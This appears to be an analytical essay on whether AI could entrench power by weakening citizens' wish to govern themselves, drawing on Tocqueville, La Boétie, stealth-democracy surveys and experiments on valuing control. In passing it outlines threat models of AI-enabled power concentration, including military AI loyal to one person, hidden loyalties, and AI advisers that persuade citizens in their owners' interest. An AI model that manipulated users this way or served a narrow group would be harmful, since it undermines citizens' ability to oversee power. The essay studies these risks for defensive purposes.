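# Could AI entrench power by weakening citizens' desire to govern themselves?

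## The claim and its premises

Democratic government depends on citizens being able to remove their rulers and, when it matters, wanting to. Most writing on artificial intelligence (AI) and political power is about how a small group with very capable AI systems might leave everyone else unable to resist. Much less has been written about whether power could become permanent because people stop wanting a say.

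The worry is roughly that AI systems will take over more of the work of understanding public questions, arguing about them and running public services, and will do it well enough that politics comes to seem unnecessary, tedious or better left to machines. People would still be allowed to vote and organise, but they would do less of it and care less about it. When the people in charge eventually did something that citizens would once have fought, too few would still want to fight it.

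Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the institute Forethought, sketched a country like this in *Why automating human labour will break our political system*, a December 2025 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, set in something like the United States after AI has automated nearly all work, elections continue, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates. They increasingly do so with AI systems that large technology companies run and that favour candidates friendly to those companies. Nobody has a job, so people depend on the state for what they have, and the candidate who promises the nicest handouts wins. Voters go along with this because they are getting rich. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what everyone else reads and believes.

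Hadshar offered the story in reply to the interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, who could not see why people would give back political rights that earlier generations had spent decades winning. Hadshar agreed that they probably wouldn't, and said that people would keep the vote but it would stop mattering. The story does not say what has happened to the voters. They may not know who decides foreign policy, they may know but have no leverage because people without jobs cannot strike, or they may not care. One way to tell would be to explain everything to them and offer them a real vote on foreign policy. Eagerness to vote would show that they had been deceived or shut out, while indifference would show that they had lost the desire to govern themselves.

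### Tocqueville's mild despotism

The idea is much older than AI. The French political thinker Alexis de Tocqueville first stated it in full in 1840, in volume II of *Democracy in America* (part 4, chapter 6). He thought "despotism" and "tyranny" were the wrong words for what he was describing and admitted that he could not find the right one. Later readers called it "soft despotism".

Tocqueville's mechanism starts from social equality. People who are all much alike owe each other little, and each withdraws into a circle of family, friends and small pleasures. A single power grows above them that provides for their security, supplies their needs and manages their main concerns. He compared it to a parent, except that it would keep people children instead of preparing them for adulthood. Because it does so much, people have less and less occasion to use their own judgement, until it has relieved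 them of "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living".

Tocqueville thought elections would not prevent this kind of servitude. Liberty Fund's *Tocqueville on the form of despotism the government would assume* quotes him, in a modern translation, as saying that a servitude "regulated, mild and peaceful" could coexist with some of the outward forms of liberty. He thought people want both to be led and to stay free, so they elect their guardians and console themselves that they chose them. He also thought the damage happens mostly in small matters, because subjection in minor affairs affects everyone every day and wears down their will, while obedience on a few great occasions burdens a few people now and then.

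That last point carries over most directly to AI, which most people first use for small tasks. The Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine* gives the example of an invented journalist, Elena, who first has an assistant summarise documents and eventually lets it set the direction of her stories, while feeling that she has never thought more independently. The example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it.

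The Cosmos essay leaves out Tocqueville's prediction that soft despotism with elections would not last. He called a state with free elections at the top and a dependent people underneath "a short-lived monster." He expected bad rulers and incapable voters to ruin it soon, after which the nation would either build freer institutions or submit to a single master. The first outcome would reverse the loss of self-government, and the second would replace soft despotism with the ordinary kind. Anyone who cites Tocqueville to argue that soft despotism would be permanent therefore needs to explain why AI would make it last longer.

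### What the terms mean

*Self-governance* means that citizens jointly make the decisions that bind them, or can overrule those decisions. In a large modern state, few people make any public decision directly, so self-governance depends mostly on the ability to overrule. *Participation* is what citizens do to influence collective decisions, such as voting, attending meetings, organising, deliberating or protesting. The *desire for self-governance* is wanting a real say in those decisions, whether or not one is using it now. A contented citizen may skip three elections without losing any of this desire, so falling turnout alone is weak evidence that the desire has declined.

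*Political efficacy* is a belief about what participation can achieve. The political scientists Campbell, Gurin and Miller originally defined it in 1954 as "the feeling that individual political action does have, or can have, an impact" (quoted in Arzheimer, 2008, *Political Efficacy*). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, divides it into internal efficacy, the sense that one can understand politics and take part, and external efficacy, the sense of having a say in what government does. Efficacy is different from desire, because someone may badly want a say and still believe that nobody in power is listening.

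*Delegation* is letting another person or an AI system judge or act for you. It is revocable if you can take the task back, which requires both the right and the skill to do it yourself. Electing a representative and asking a chatbot how to vote are examples of delegation. Self-governance has always involved a lot of delegation.

*Entrenched power* is power that the people subject to it can no longer remove or redirect by any available means. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs similarly call disempowerment "structurally entrenched" when it forms a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Neither definition requires the power to last forever. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she distrusts "forever" claims in general, and that extreme concentration would be bad enough if it lasted a hundred years, or ten.

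### What AI assistants and agents can do now

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model, which has learned from vast amounts of text to produce fluent answers. A citizen can ask one to explain a ballot measure, summarise a budget, compare candidates against a list of priorities or write a letter to the council. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser and email. Given a goal, it plans the steps, carries them out and adjusts to the results. Agents can now do much of what a competent person does at a computer, including researching and drafting a policy proposal or handling the routine work of a campaign. Language models can also sort thousands of public comments into themes, and conversations with them can shift voters' preferences on contested issues, as *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (discussed below) notes, citing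 earlier experiments. AI has already spread through many parts of democratic government, largely without citizens' notice or consent, according to Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025).

### Other routes to the same place

AI could help entrench power in several ways unrelated to what citizens want. These differ in where the obstacle to self-government lies.

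| Route | What most citizens want | What stops them |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | The government they chose | Armed force that obeys whoever seized power |
| Surveillance and repression | Different rulers, or different policies | The state identifies opponents early and punishes them |
| Deception | A say, which they would use if they understood the situation | False beliefs about who decides and what is happening |
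| Exclusion | A say, which they know they lack | They have nothing left that the rulers need |
| Loss of desire | Comfort, security and to be left alone | At first, nothing |

The first four have a fairly developed literature. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from 80,000 Hours, describes how someone might train military AI systems to be loyal to one person. A coup would then no longer need thousands of willing soldiers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) covers surveillance: AI could let an authoritarian government search huge amounts of data for dissenters, though the same tools might catch people plotting a coup. For deception, the 80,000 Hours profile describes a scenario in the early 2030s in which citizens ask their personal AI advisers about a merger between two AI companies. The advisers run on those companies' own models, and they argue persuasively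 that the merger serves the national interest. Exclusion is the bleakest of the four, because if machines do all the economic and military work, strikes and uprisings have no force, however many people join them.

On all four routes, people would push back if someone removed the obstacle. Much of the optimism in the 80,000 Hours profile rests on this. The profile argues that preventing extreme concentration is in almost everyone's interest, and that people who hold power today, including voters, will try very hard to keep it if they can tell what is going on. Qureshi raised the same point as an objection to Hadshar, saying that practically nobody wants this outcome. Hadshar replied that change might come too fast for people to react, or might leave them too confused to coordinate. In both cases, people would still want to resist. On the fifth route they might not, and their interest in having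 a say wouldn't protect them if nobody acted on it.

Real cases will be mixed. Hadshar worries that people will "sell their birthright" for a large enough sum. These people may still value what they are selling and may want it back. She also imagines voters who press for better handouts and ignore checks and balances because they fail to foresee why the checks will matter. Neither case is quite a loss of desire, but either could lead to one, most obviously in children who grow up after the sale.

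The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. The Cosmos essay contrasts Montesquieu, who wanted to divide power so that no one could hold too much of it, with Tocqueville, who looked to the habits of citizens. Auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties fits Montesquieu's approach. Hadshar thinks such audits would help against a coup but do little against gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation. They would do just as little for a public that has lost interest in governing itself. The Cosmos essay also says that soft despotism is not concentrated in one place. If so, it may be bad for people without entrenching anyone in particular, which is a problem for the claim about permanent power because that claim requires someone who holds the power.

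### The five premises

The claim needs all five of the following:

1. Self-governance lasts only if enough people want it.
2. That desire depends on practice and on being needed.
3. AI reduces both the practice and the need.
4. The loss does not correct itself.
5. Citizens can then no longer remove the people in power.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 are empirical. Premises 1 and 5 are mostly empirical too, but each contains a conceptual problem, and these problems cause some of the disagreement about the whole claim.

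People can lose the wish to govern themselves and still have the ability, which is a problem for premise 1. On the definition above, a country with honest elections and bored voters still governs itself, because the voters could overrule their rulers. So the premise has to be a causal claim that when citizens neglect institutions, the institutions decay or ambitious people capture them. That seems plausible, but it depends on how many citizens count as "enough". If a small, alert minority can keep institutions honest for everyone else, most of the population could lose interest without much consequence.

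Premise 2 is easy to confuse with a better-supported claim about skill. *Agora* (2026), a paper on using AI personas to teach people how to find consensus, starts from the view in democratic theory that civic competence comes from practice. Even if that view is right, people can lose a skill and still want to use it. Someone who has given up an instrument, for example, may still want to play. The premise needs separate evidence that people's desire for a say fades when they stop taking part, and that it fades when rulers no longer depend on people's work, taxes or cooperation.

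Andrew Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* gives a rival account of where the desire comes from. Sorota takes from Hegel and Francis Fukuyama the idea that people have a basic need for the social order to recognize them as free and equal. People who are denied this recognition become resentful, and Sorota reads contemporary populism as that resentment. Yet the essay also warns that civic agency will atrophy like a muscle as people defer to machines. These predictions are in tension, because people who feel ignored by algorithms may turn angry, and angry people don't usually lack political desire. Both could happen, to different people or at different stages, but Sorota does not say which effect would be stronger.

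On premise 3, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that citizens who outsource forming opinions to language models may end up with less coherent preferences and be less able to reason independently. If a system produces a consensus without deliberation, citizens also miss the learning that would have made the agreement worth having. AI also makes deferring more convenient, and Sorota says representative democracy has already accustomed people to a "paradigm of deference", in which they state preferences every few years and leave the rest to officials and experts.

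AI could also help citizens govern themselves. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) points out that widely available agents could strengthen citizens and grassroots groups by drafting policy proposals and managing activist campaigns, although they could equally strengthen elites if access is unequal. Sorota himself describes vTaiwan, a platform that used machine learning to map thousands of public comments and find areas of agreement on issues such as ride-sharing rules. Premise 3 therefore can't follow from AI's capabilities alone. It depends on whether people use the time and help they gain to do more politics or less, and on how much they were doing before. If most citizens already take little part in politics between elections, AI can't reduce their participation much, and most of the damage would have to come from their no longer being needed.

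Premise 4 is the hardest to test early, because it concerns what happens after the loss. Sorota's examples give mixed evidence. The Dutch government used automated systems to police welfare benefits and falsely accused more than 20,000 families of fraud. People noticed and objected, and the scandal contributed to the whole government's resignation in 2021. But that injustice was conspicuous, and soft despotism is supposed to be pleasant. Sorota's other example is the Soviet Union. By the 1970s, many Soviet citizens had learned that their own judgement made no difference, and many struggled to take part constructively after Mikhail Gorbachev opened up public debate in the 1980s. This supports the idea that political habits recover slowly, but it is poor evidence for premise 5, since the Soviet state collapsed within a few years anyway.

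The conceptual problem in premise 5 is that citizens who don't remove a ruler may still be able to. Power is entrenched only if an attempt to remove it would fail. If citizens lose the desire to govern themselves, nobody makes the attempt, but that loss alone doesn't take away the means of removal. For power to be entrenched, those means would have to disappear before people change their minds. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a 2026 call for grant applications, names three ways authoritarian institutions end: leaders age and die, foreign powers intervene, or citizens rebel. Loss of desire rules out only rebellion. The other two routes would also have to be blocked, and AI might do that, for instance by preserving a leader's goals after death. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also raises the possibility of agreements that AI makes strongly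 binding and that persist even if every party comes to regret them.

The claim needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the conclusion about 33%. The premises are probably not independent, since premises 3 and 5 are both more likely if AI does nearly all the work. Still, even good evidence for one premise does little to establish the claim. A reader could also accept all five and deny that anything has gone wrong, if people gave up their say freely and not because they had come to want only what was available.

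### How little work there is on it

Little research exists on AI-enabled power concentration. The 80,000 Hours profile counts a few dozen people working on it at a handful of organisations and, as of September 2025, lists one public grant round, worth $4 million. This research barely mentions loss of civic desire. Stead and Hobbs list four kinds of disempowerment (political, economic, coercive and epistemic) and five ways in which power becomes entrenched. The closest of the five are human redundancy, where rulers no longer need people's labour or cooperation, and technological dependency, where a society cannot function without its AI systems. In both, people have lost leverage or alternatives rather than the desire to govern themselves. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* mentions that AI-made content could encourage complacency, as part of a broader point about distraction and misinformation.

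Wider surveys of AI risk do include a related worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, lists "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and come to feel disempowered or grow mentally feeble. This definition mainly concerns individuals and their own lives. One anonymous participant went further and imagined people handing so many decisions to the tools of two leading companies that their critical thinking declines and the owners gain influence.

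Longview Philanthropy's call is probably the best guide to what funders consider important, since it offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year and closed only in July 2026. It lists twelve priority areas, including secret loyalties, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and the location of computing power. None is about civic motivation. The two closest are political economy, which includes the danger that governments living on AI revenue stop depending on citizens for money, and AI tools to inform and empower citizens. In the second area, Longview invites work on platforms for collective deliberation and on "faithful AI delegates", systems that would represent their users accurately. If premise 3 is right, these two projects could have opposite effects, because a platform gives people practice in politics, while even a perfectly faithful delegate might leave its user with less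 of it.

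## What it means to want self-governance

Someone who wants a hand in making political decisions would lose a great deal by leaving them to an AI delegate, even a faithful one that decides well, whereas someone who only wants good decisions would lose nothing.

A person who wants self-governance wants a real say, meaning one that the people in charge have to act on once enough citizens agree. A suggestion box isn't enough, because they can ignore it. The person also wants to share power with other citizens, unlike someone who would like to run the country alone. This desire is a disposition, so it may not show on an ordinary day, but it would show in what people did if somebody offered them a say or tried to take one away.

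This makes the desire hard to measure, and most available data measure something close to it. Participation is the easiest to count, and the legal scholar Richard Posner thought it was sufficient evidence. He argued that if a day spent discussing the issues were worthwhile, nobody would have to pay voters to do it. But people can participate only when they have the opportunity. *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?* (Neblo, Esterling and colleagues, 2010) cites an earlier survey in which 85% of Americans who had never attended a meeting on public issues had never been invited to one.

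Political skill and a sense of efficacy don't show that people want to govern themselves either. Plenty of accountants could understand their city's budget and would expect the council to listen to them, but would still rather not get involved.

Trust in government is also different from wanting self-governance. In the Program for Public Consultation's *National Democracy Questionnaire 2026*, a US survey from May 2026, 38.8% of respondents said they could trust the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. The figure was 53.0% among Republicans, 30.4% among Democrats and 20.8% among independents. The gap between the parties probably has a lot to do with who holds the White House. Republicans and Democrats probably don't differ nearly as much in how far they want to govern themselves.

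Approval of democracy is the least informative of these measures. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters it is very important for the country to remain a democracy. But they may be thinking of free speech, fair courts or prosperity, all of which a person can value without wanting to overrule anyone.

### Four residents who stayed at home

Imagine a city with 100,000 adult residents where an AI service drafts the annual budget, using departments' requests, last year's spending and thousands of complaints. The council nearly always passes the draft unchanged. Residents can force a public vote by collecting 5,000 signatures, and a majority of those voting can send the draft back. Most residents like the service because the roads have improved and taxes haven't gone up. Last year a petition about bus fares led to a vote, but only 12% of residents took part, and the draft passed.

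Here are four of the residents who didn't vote.

| Resident | Why they stayed at home | What they would do if the council abolished the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Marta, contented | The budget seemed fine | Object, though perhaps only by signing something |
| Leon, discouraged | He thinks the council would find a way round a No | Resent it, and say he saw it coming |
| Priya, on standby | She read the draft and found nothing worth a fight | Organise against it |
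| Tom, who wants no say | He would refuse a vote if someone offered him one | Nothing |

All four count the same in a turnout figure, and most surveys would separate only some of them. A question about trust would single out Leon, and a question about interest in politics would single out Priya. *Standby citizens* (Amnå and Ekman, 2013) calls people like Priya standby citizens, meaning that they keep informed and are willing and able to take part but, for the time being, don't. A question about satisfaction would group Marta and Tom together.

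Leon still wants a say but has given up on getting one. Researchers who study passive citizens often call this alienation and distinguish it from apathy. *Apathy or alienation?* (Dahl, Amnå and colleagues, 2017) applied the distinction to young people in eight European Union countries, at a time when more young Europeans were expressing alienation and distrust. The difference matters because a council that started listening might persuade Leon to take part again, but Tom wouldn't care.

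Only Tom clearly lacks the desire, and even his case needs checking, since he might refuse a vote because he is busy, feels unqualified or suspects the vote is a sham. To rule these out, the city would have to offer him a vote that takes five minutes, explain the choice to him and show that the result binds the council. He might also be happy for his neighbours to decide and ready to defend their right to do so. That would help preserve the institution, even though he wouldn't want a say himself.

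Marta's case is harder to judge. Nobody has threatened her vote, so nobody knows how she would respond, and she may not know either. Over ten good years she could come to feel as Tom does without any change in her behaviour or in how satisfied she says she is. That shift would be very easy to miss, and it is roughly what people who worry about AI and civic desire expect.

### What people want a say for

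How the AI service affects Marta depends on why she wanted a say. If she wanted a vote as a way to get good budgets, she has less reason to want it when the service writes better budgets than she and her neighbours could. It's hard to call this a corruption of her values, since she still wants good budgets and now gets better ones.

She may instead want protection against abuse. This is also a practical reason, but good budgets don't remove it, because she would still need the right to reject a budget if the service failed or somebody adjusted it to favour their friends. After many years without needing that right, however, people may let it lapse, as they tend to do with insurance.

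Some people want control for its own sake. *Beyond Outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2004) uses the term "procedural utility" for the satisfaction people get from how a decision is made, rather than from its outcome. Someone who values making a decision personally may keep making it even when a delegate would do better on average. If a resident wants a say in the budget for this reason, better services will not satisfy that desire.

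People may also want recognition as equals, the need that Sorota takes from Hegel. Giovanola (2026), in *AI and Democratic Citizenship*, argues that democracy concerns both the fair distribution of rights and resources and whether citizens relate to one another as free equals. An equal vote gives every resident the same standing, even if it never changes a budget. AI's effect on this standing is less obvious. If a machine ruled everyone and no human controlled it, no person would rank above another, and someone who cared only about equality might not mind. In a real city, though, people set the service's priorities and renew its contract, and residents who have no part in those decisions are not the equals of those who do.

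So a competent AI service would probably weaken the desire for a say quickly in people who want one for the results, slowly in people who want one as insurance, and perhaps not at all in people who want control or equal standing. Giovanola warns of a democratic erosion that "presents itself as convenience and efficiency". That description fits best where most people wanted a say for the results.

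### Whether people want a say at all

The best-known argument that most people don't want to govern themselves is *Stealth Democracy* (2002), by the political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse. They argue that Americans dislike politics and would like government to run out of sight, with caring, unbiased officials who don't need instructions from the public. In their view, people vote in referendums or turn up at meetings because they fear that politicians will enrich themselves, so they treat involvement as "medicine they must take". They think most people would happily leave governing to politicians if politicians were honest. The book's chapter *Attitudes toward Specific Processes* reports, however, that respondents placed themselves in the middle of a scale from direct democracy to leaving decisions to institutions. They are unhappy with political elites but don't want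 the work of replacing them.

If this is right, the city's AI service is close to what people have been asking for, because it wouldn't use the budget to advance a career or give contracts to relatives. Residents would hand over the budget with relief, and nobody would have to weaken their desire for a say, because most of them never had much of one.

The book's measure of the stealth attitude consists of four statements:

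- Elected officials would do more good if they stopped talking and acted.
- What people call compromise in politics is really selling out one's principles.
- Government would run better if successful business people made the decisions.
- Government would run better if unelected, independent experts made the decisions, and not politicians or the people.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found that less than a third of Americans agreed with each of the two statements that would move decisions away from elected representatives (32% for the one about business people and 31% for the one about experts). When Neblo and colleagues repeated the questions, 66% agreed that officials should stop talking and 43% agreed with the statement about compromise. Those two statements are complaints about how politicians behave, which an enthusiastic voter might share. None of the four measures whether respondents want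 a say.

The wording of the statements also matters a good deal. Neblo and colleagues wrote a positive counterpart to each stealth statement. Of their respondents, 92% agreed that officials should debate thoroughly before major changes, and 83% agreed that openness and a willingness to compromise are important. Many people agreed with both versions, and scores on the two sets of statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.07). If the stealth statements measured a settled dislike of democratic argument, people who agreed with them should have rejected the opposite statements. Neblo and colleagues concluded that the positive statements capture how people think representative democracy should work. In their view, the stealth statements capture what people would accept as an improvement on what they have.

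Both sides of the dispute think that people's willingness to take part in politics depends on how corrupt it seems, but they expect opposite effects. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse expect people to withdraw if politics gets cleaner, while defenders of deliberative democracy, who think that legitimate decisions need public reasoning, expect people to join in. In September 2008, Neblo and colleagues tested this more directly by asking 404 Americans whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and then asking the same question about more influence. For 62% of respondents, cleaner politics would raise their interest and dirtier politics would lower it, which is the deliberative pattern. Only 8% showed the opposite, or "stealth", pattern, and 30% gave the same answer both times. When the question was about discussion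 sessions with a member of Congress, people with the deliberative pattern outnumbered those with the stealth pattern by more than eleven to one.

The test is neat, but it relies on people's predictions of their own behaviour and varies only corruption. An AI service might also make politics more competent, and someone who would take part if corruption ended might still not do so if government already worked well.

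The same research included two larger surveys in 2006. One described a session in which citizens would discuss policy, and randomly varied whether it lasted an hour or a day, whether it was online or in person, whether it included officials, and whether participants would be paid $25. Across all versions, 83% of respondents said they would be at least somewhat interested. The session's length made no detectable difference, which suggests that some respondents weren't thinking hard about giving up a day.

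In the other survey, researchers offered people in 13 congressional districts a real chance to discuss immigration policy online with their own member of Congress, and 65% accepted. The researchers assigned some of those who accepted to a session, and 34% of them attended. Multiplying the two rates suggests that about 22% of the people asked would attend if given a session. That may be an overestimate, because the people invited belonged to a standing survey panel and had already shown some willingness to answer questions. But 22% is a lot for something that required four questionnaires, background reading and an hour at a fixed time.

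In the hypothetical survey, younger people, racial minorities and people on lower incomes were more willing than others to take part, the reverse of the normal pattern in politics. Unexpectedly, people who agreed strongly with the four stealth democracy statements were also more likely than others to accept the real invitation. They were not especially eager when the researchers offered an otherwise identical session with an immigration expert instead of the member of Congress. Neblo and colleagues think the invitation itself changed these people's minds, because a politician who offers a time and date to talk is evidently not the kind they had been complaining about. On this reading, people settle for stealth democracy when they don't believe that anyone in office will listen. People like Leon would then be much more common in the city than people like Tom.

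This is good evidence that many people want to be heard, but weaker evidence that they want a say in the sense used here. A member of Congress can spend a pleasant hour with constituents and then vote against their wishes. People who enjoy being consulted might be satisfied with an AI service that asked for their views at length but gave them no power to reject the result.

The stealth attitude has also lasted, and part of it now looks more harmful. *Are Stealth Democrats Really Committed to Democracy?* (2022) reports a November 2018 survey of 1,500 Americans, which found that a substantial part of the electorate still wanted quick decisions without debate or compromise. Many of these people would also support leaders who bend the rules for their supporters and act aggressively against opponents. They may care a great deal about politics, but they want their own side to win. A country could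 be full of people like this and have few who would defend everyone's right to overrule the government.

The American evidence suggests that most people want some say in how they are governed, but few want to spend much time on it. Nearly all of this evidence dates from before anyone could delegate the work to capable AI. A later section covers surveys specifically about AI in government.

### What people will pay for control

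People can say in a survey that they value control without giving anything up for it, so a good test is whether they will sacrifice something to keep making a decision themselves. The economists Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz designed an experiment to test this in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). The difficulty is that people usually keep a decision because they expect to make it better than someone else would, not because they value control for its own sake.

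In the experiment, a participant could keep the right to make a decision that affected two people's earnings or pass it to the other person. The participant stated how much effort the other person would have to put in to make delegating as attractive as keeping control. The experimenters then turned these two options into plain lotteries, with the same odds and payoffs but no decision attached, and asked what each lottery was worth. A participant who cared only about money should have valued the two about equally. The large majority valued the lottery that came from delegating more, which means they had required extra money to give up control. That extra amount measures how much they valued control itself.

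A laboratory decision right differs from a vote because the participant decides alone and the choice takes effect, while a single voter almost never settles anything. Suppose a million other people vote on a yes-or-no question, and all anyone knows beforehand is that Yes will get between 45% and 55%, with every result in that range equally likely. About 100,000 counts are then possible, and the others tie in only one of them, so one more vote has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the matter. If the value of control shrinks in proportion to the amount of control, someone who would pay $20 to decide a question alone should pay a fiftieth of a cent to vote on it.

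People often seem to care much more than that about their right to vote, probably for reasons other than deciding the result, such as equal standing, protection, or belonging to a group that governs itself. Later experiments support this, suggesting that people who keep decisions for themselves in the laboratory often do so because they like to rely on themselves. Voting doesn't satisfy that wish, because a voter relies on a million other people. So the experiments show that people value control over their own affairs, but they provide little evidence about whether the residents would miss their budget vote.

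Frey and Stutzer studied actual political rights in Switzerland, where cantons differ in how much direct democracy they give their citizens. Foreigners living in a canton use its roads and schools but can't vote there. Both groups live with the results of direct democracy, so if stronger democratic rights raise citizens' life satisfaction more than foreigners', the extra satisfaction should come from having the rights. Frey and Stutzer found this extra effect in more than 6,000 interviews, and found that using the rights added nothing to it. Their explanation is that people have the right all year but spend only a few hours voting, and that they can value a right they rarely or never exercise.

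If this is correct, Marta gets something from her vote even when she doesn't cast it. But the finding is shaky. The comparison assumes that cantons with more direct democracy don't treat their foreigners worse in other ways. Frey and Stutzer defend this assumption by arguing that national law sets nearly all the economic restrictions on foreigners. Later work has cast doubt on the wider claim that direct democracy makes the Swiss happier. Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer data and found no robust link once they took language into account. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2012), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, compared all 26 cantons and found very little support for the assumption behind the claim.

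Comparing citizens with foreigners in the same canton may solve part of the language problem, since both live among the same neighbours, but not all of it, because foreigners bring their own languages and habits. Happiness is also an indirect guide to desire. People want plenty of things that don't make them more satisfied with life, and a Swiss citizen whose vote adds nothing to her happiness might still be furious if she lost it.

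### Whether apathy is harmless

Some political scientists of the 1950s would not have been alarmed if Tom's attitude had spread through the city. In *Voting* (1954), a study of an American election campaign, Bernard Berelson argued that democracy works better when some citizens don't care much about politics, because people with an intense interest tend to be rigid partisans, while the less interested leave room for compromise. W. H. Morris-Jones's *In Defence of Apathy*, published the same year, argued that the idea of a duty to vote belongs more to totalitarian than to liberal thinking, and that the apathetic are a useful counterweight to fanatics.

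They had a point. The rule-bending enthusiasts in the 2018 survey are the kind of citizen Berelson worried about, and a city where everybody fought over every line of the budget would be a miserable place to live. A free society should also let people spend their time on things other than politics.

The main reply came from Carole Pateman in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). Pateman argued that critics of ambitious democracy had attacked a "classical" theory that no major thinker had held. On the participatory view, people become capable and responsible citizens by taking part, so widespread passivity partly reflects institutions that give them nothing to do. This claim about the effects of practice depends on premise 2. A simpler objection, which doesn't depend on that premise, is that apathy is unevenly spread. The young and the poor take less part in ordinary politics than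 others, and if they are the ones who stay quiet, the room for compromise that Berelson valued comes largely at their expense.

The defence of apathy also depends on who the quiet people are. A city of Toms would look as calm as a city of Martas and Priyas, but only the Martas and Priyas could still throw out a bad budget. Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba recognised this in their 1963 comparison of five countries. They too made room for some passivity, but their ideal was the "potentially active citizen", who leaves most matters to officials and has "the potential to act if there is a need".

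Amnå and Ekman looked for such people among 863 pupils in a Swedish city, with an average age of 16.6. They sorted the pupils by their interest in politics and their political activity in the past year, such as collecting signatures or attending a meeting. This produced four groups: 51 active pupils, 401 on standby, 226 unengaged and 185 disillusioned. The standby pupils followed the news as closely as the active ones and liked politics as much. They were less confident than the active pupils, but more confident than the other two groups, that they could do things like persuade others to sign a petition. They were also more satisfied with Swedish democracy than the active pupils were.

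Nearly half of these teenagers were paying attention without doing much, and a count of activists would have missed them. But the survey measured interest and confidence only once, and did not test the assumption that such people would act when it mattered. Abdelzadeh, Lundberg and Amnå tested it in *When Standby Citizens Step In* by following adolescents over time. Standby adolescents were significantly more likely to become active and less likely to drop out of politics. Those who became active had grown less satisfied with the government's performance, while those who stayed on standby had not. This is encouraging, but Swedish teenagers with high trust in their institutions may not be typical of people elsewhere.

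Premise 1 was that self-governance lasts only if enough people want it. In the city, one adult in twenty can force a vote on the budget, so a small number of people like Priya can start a challenge. Winning it takes a majority of those who turn out. Tom won't vote, so he doesn't affect the result, but Marta does, because she may well turn out to defend a service she likes. "Enough" therefore means some people who are watching and ready to act, and a larger number who would back them when asked, though nobody has to be constantly active.

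The Swedish adolescents responded to the government's performance, which is a reason for concern. An AI service could perform very well while control of the budget moved out of residents' reach. People who act only when services get worse might do nothing if the council raised the signature requirement from 5,000 to 50,000 in a year when the buses ran on time.

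## When giving up self-governance is a free choice and when it is an adapted preference

Suppose that a few decades from now most people have no wish to overrule those who govern them and are glad to be rid of the chore. It is hard to say who has been harmed, because their roads are good, their evenings are free, and nobody forced them to give anything up.

Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a preference by changing the facts to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the facts. A government whose citizens want a say can give them one or wait until they stop wanting it, and citizens would report the same satisfaction in a survey either way. If a society does well whenever people get what they want, nothing has gone wrong in the second case. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about AI. A system that satisfies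 the preferences people express may be respecting their agency, or it may have shaped those preferences, and people's satisfaction doesn't reveal which.

If people are content to give up self-governance, any objection has to rest on something other than discontent. Philosophers have mostly looked at how this preference arose and what people lose by acting on it.

### La Boétie on custom

The French judge Étienne de La Boétie gave an early answer in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, an essay published in 1576 whose authorship scholars still debate. He asked why whole nations obey a single ruler who has only the power they hand him. His main explanation is custom. The first generation submits under force, but the next obeys willingly and sees the arrangement as natural, since "one never pines for what he has never known" (quoted from the translation titled *Anti-Dictator*). He rejected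 fear as the explanation because he thought one man might frighten ten people but not a million.

Pleasure can also lead people to accept being ruled. La Boétie tells how Cyrus of Persia dealt with a revolt in the Lydian city of Sardis. Cyrus didn't want to sack the city or keep an army there, so he opened taverns, brothels and public games, and never had to fight the Lydians again. La Boétie also describes a milder case that is closer to the worry about AI, in which people find someone who protects and governs them well. They may get into the habit of depending on him and grant him special powers. La Boétie thought this unwise even if the man was good, because it moves him from where he was doing good to where he can do harm.

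One of La Boétie's own stories shows a weakness in his argument about custom. A Persian governor urges two visiting Spartans to enter the king's service, and they reply that he has tried only the king's favour and knows nothing about liberty. But the Spartans have tried only liberty, and La Boétie concedes that they spoke as they had learned to speak. If custom explains why the governor is content to serve the king, it also explains why the Spartans wouldn't be. A useful test therefore has to distinguish the histories that discredit a preference from those that don't.

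### Sour grapes and character planning

The social theorist Jon Elster tried to distinguish free choices from adapted preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983). His example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. An *adaptive preference* is one that has shrunk or shifted to fit the options a person has. The person holds it because they believe something is out of reach, not because of the merits of what is left. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, reports that Elster thought such preferences undermine autonomy because they form without the person's awareness.

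Elster contrasted this with *character planning*, in which people know that an option is closed and deliberately cultivate wants they can fulfil. A runner with a ruined knee is planning if she takes up swimming and works at liking it, but if she decides that running was always stupid, that is sour grapes. Elster noticed that people who adapt this way tend to disparage the lost option more than they need to. In politics, "I have better things to do than sit on committees" sounds like planning, and "committees never did anyone any good" sounds like sour grapes, though it may also be true.

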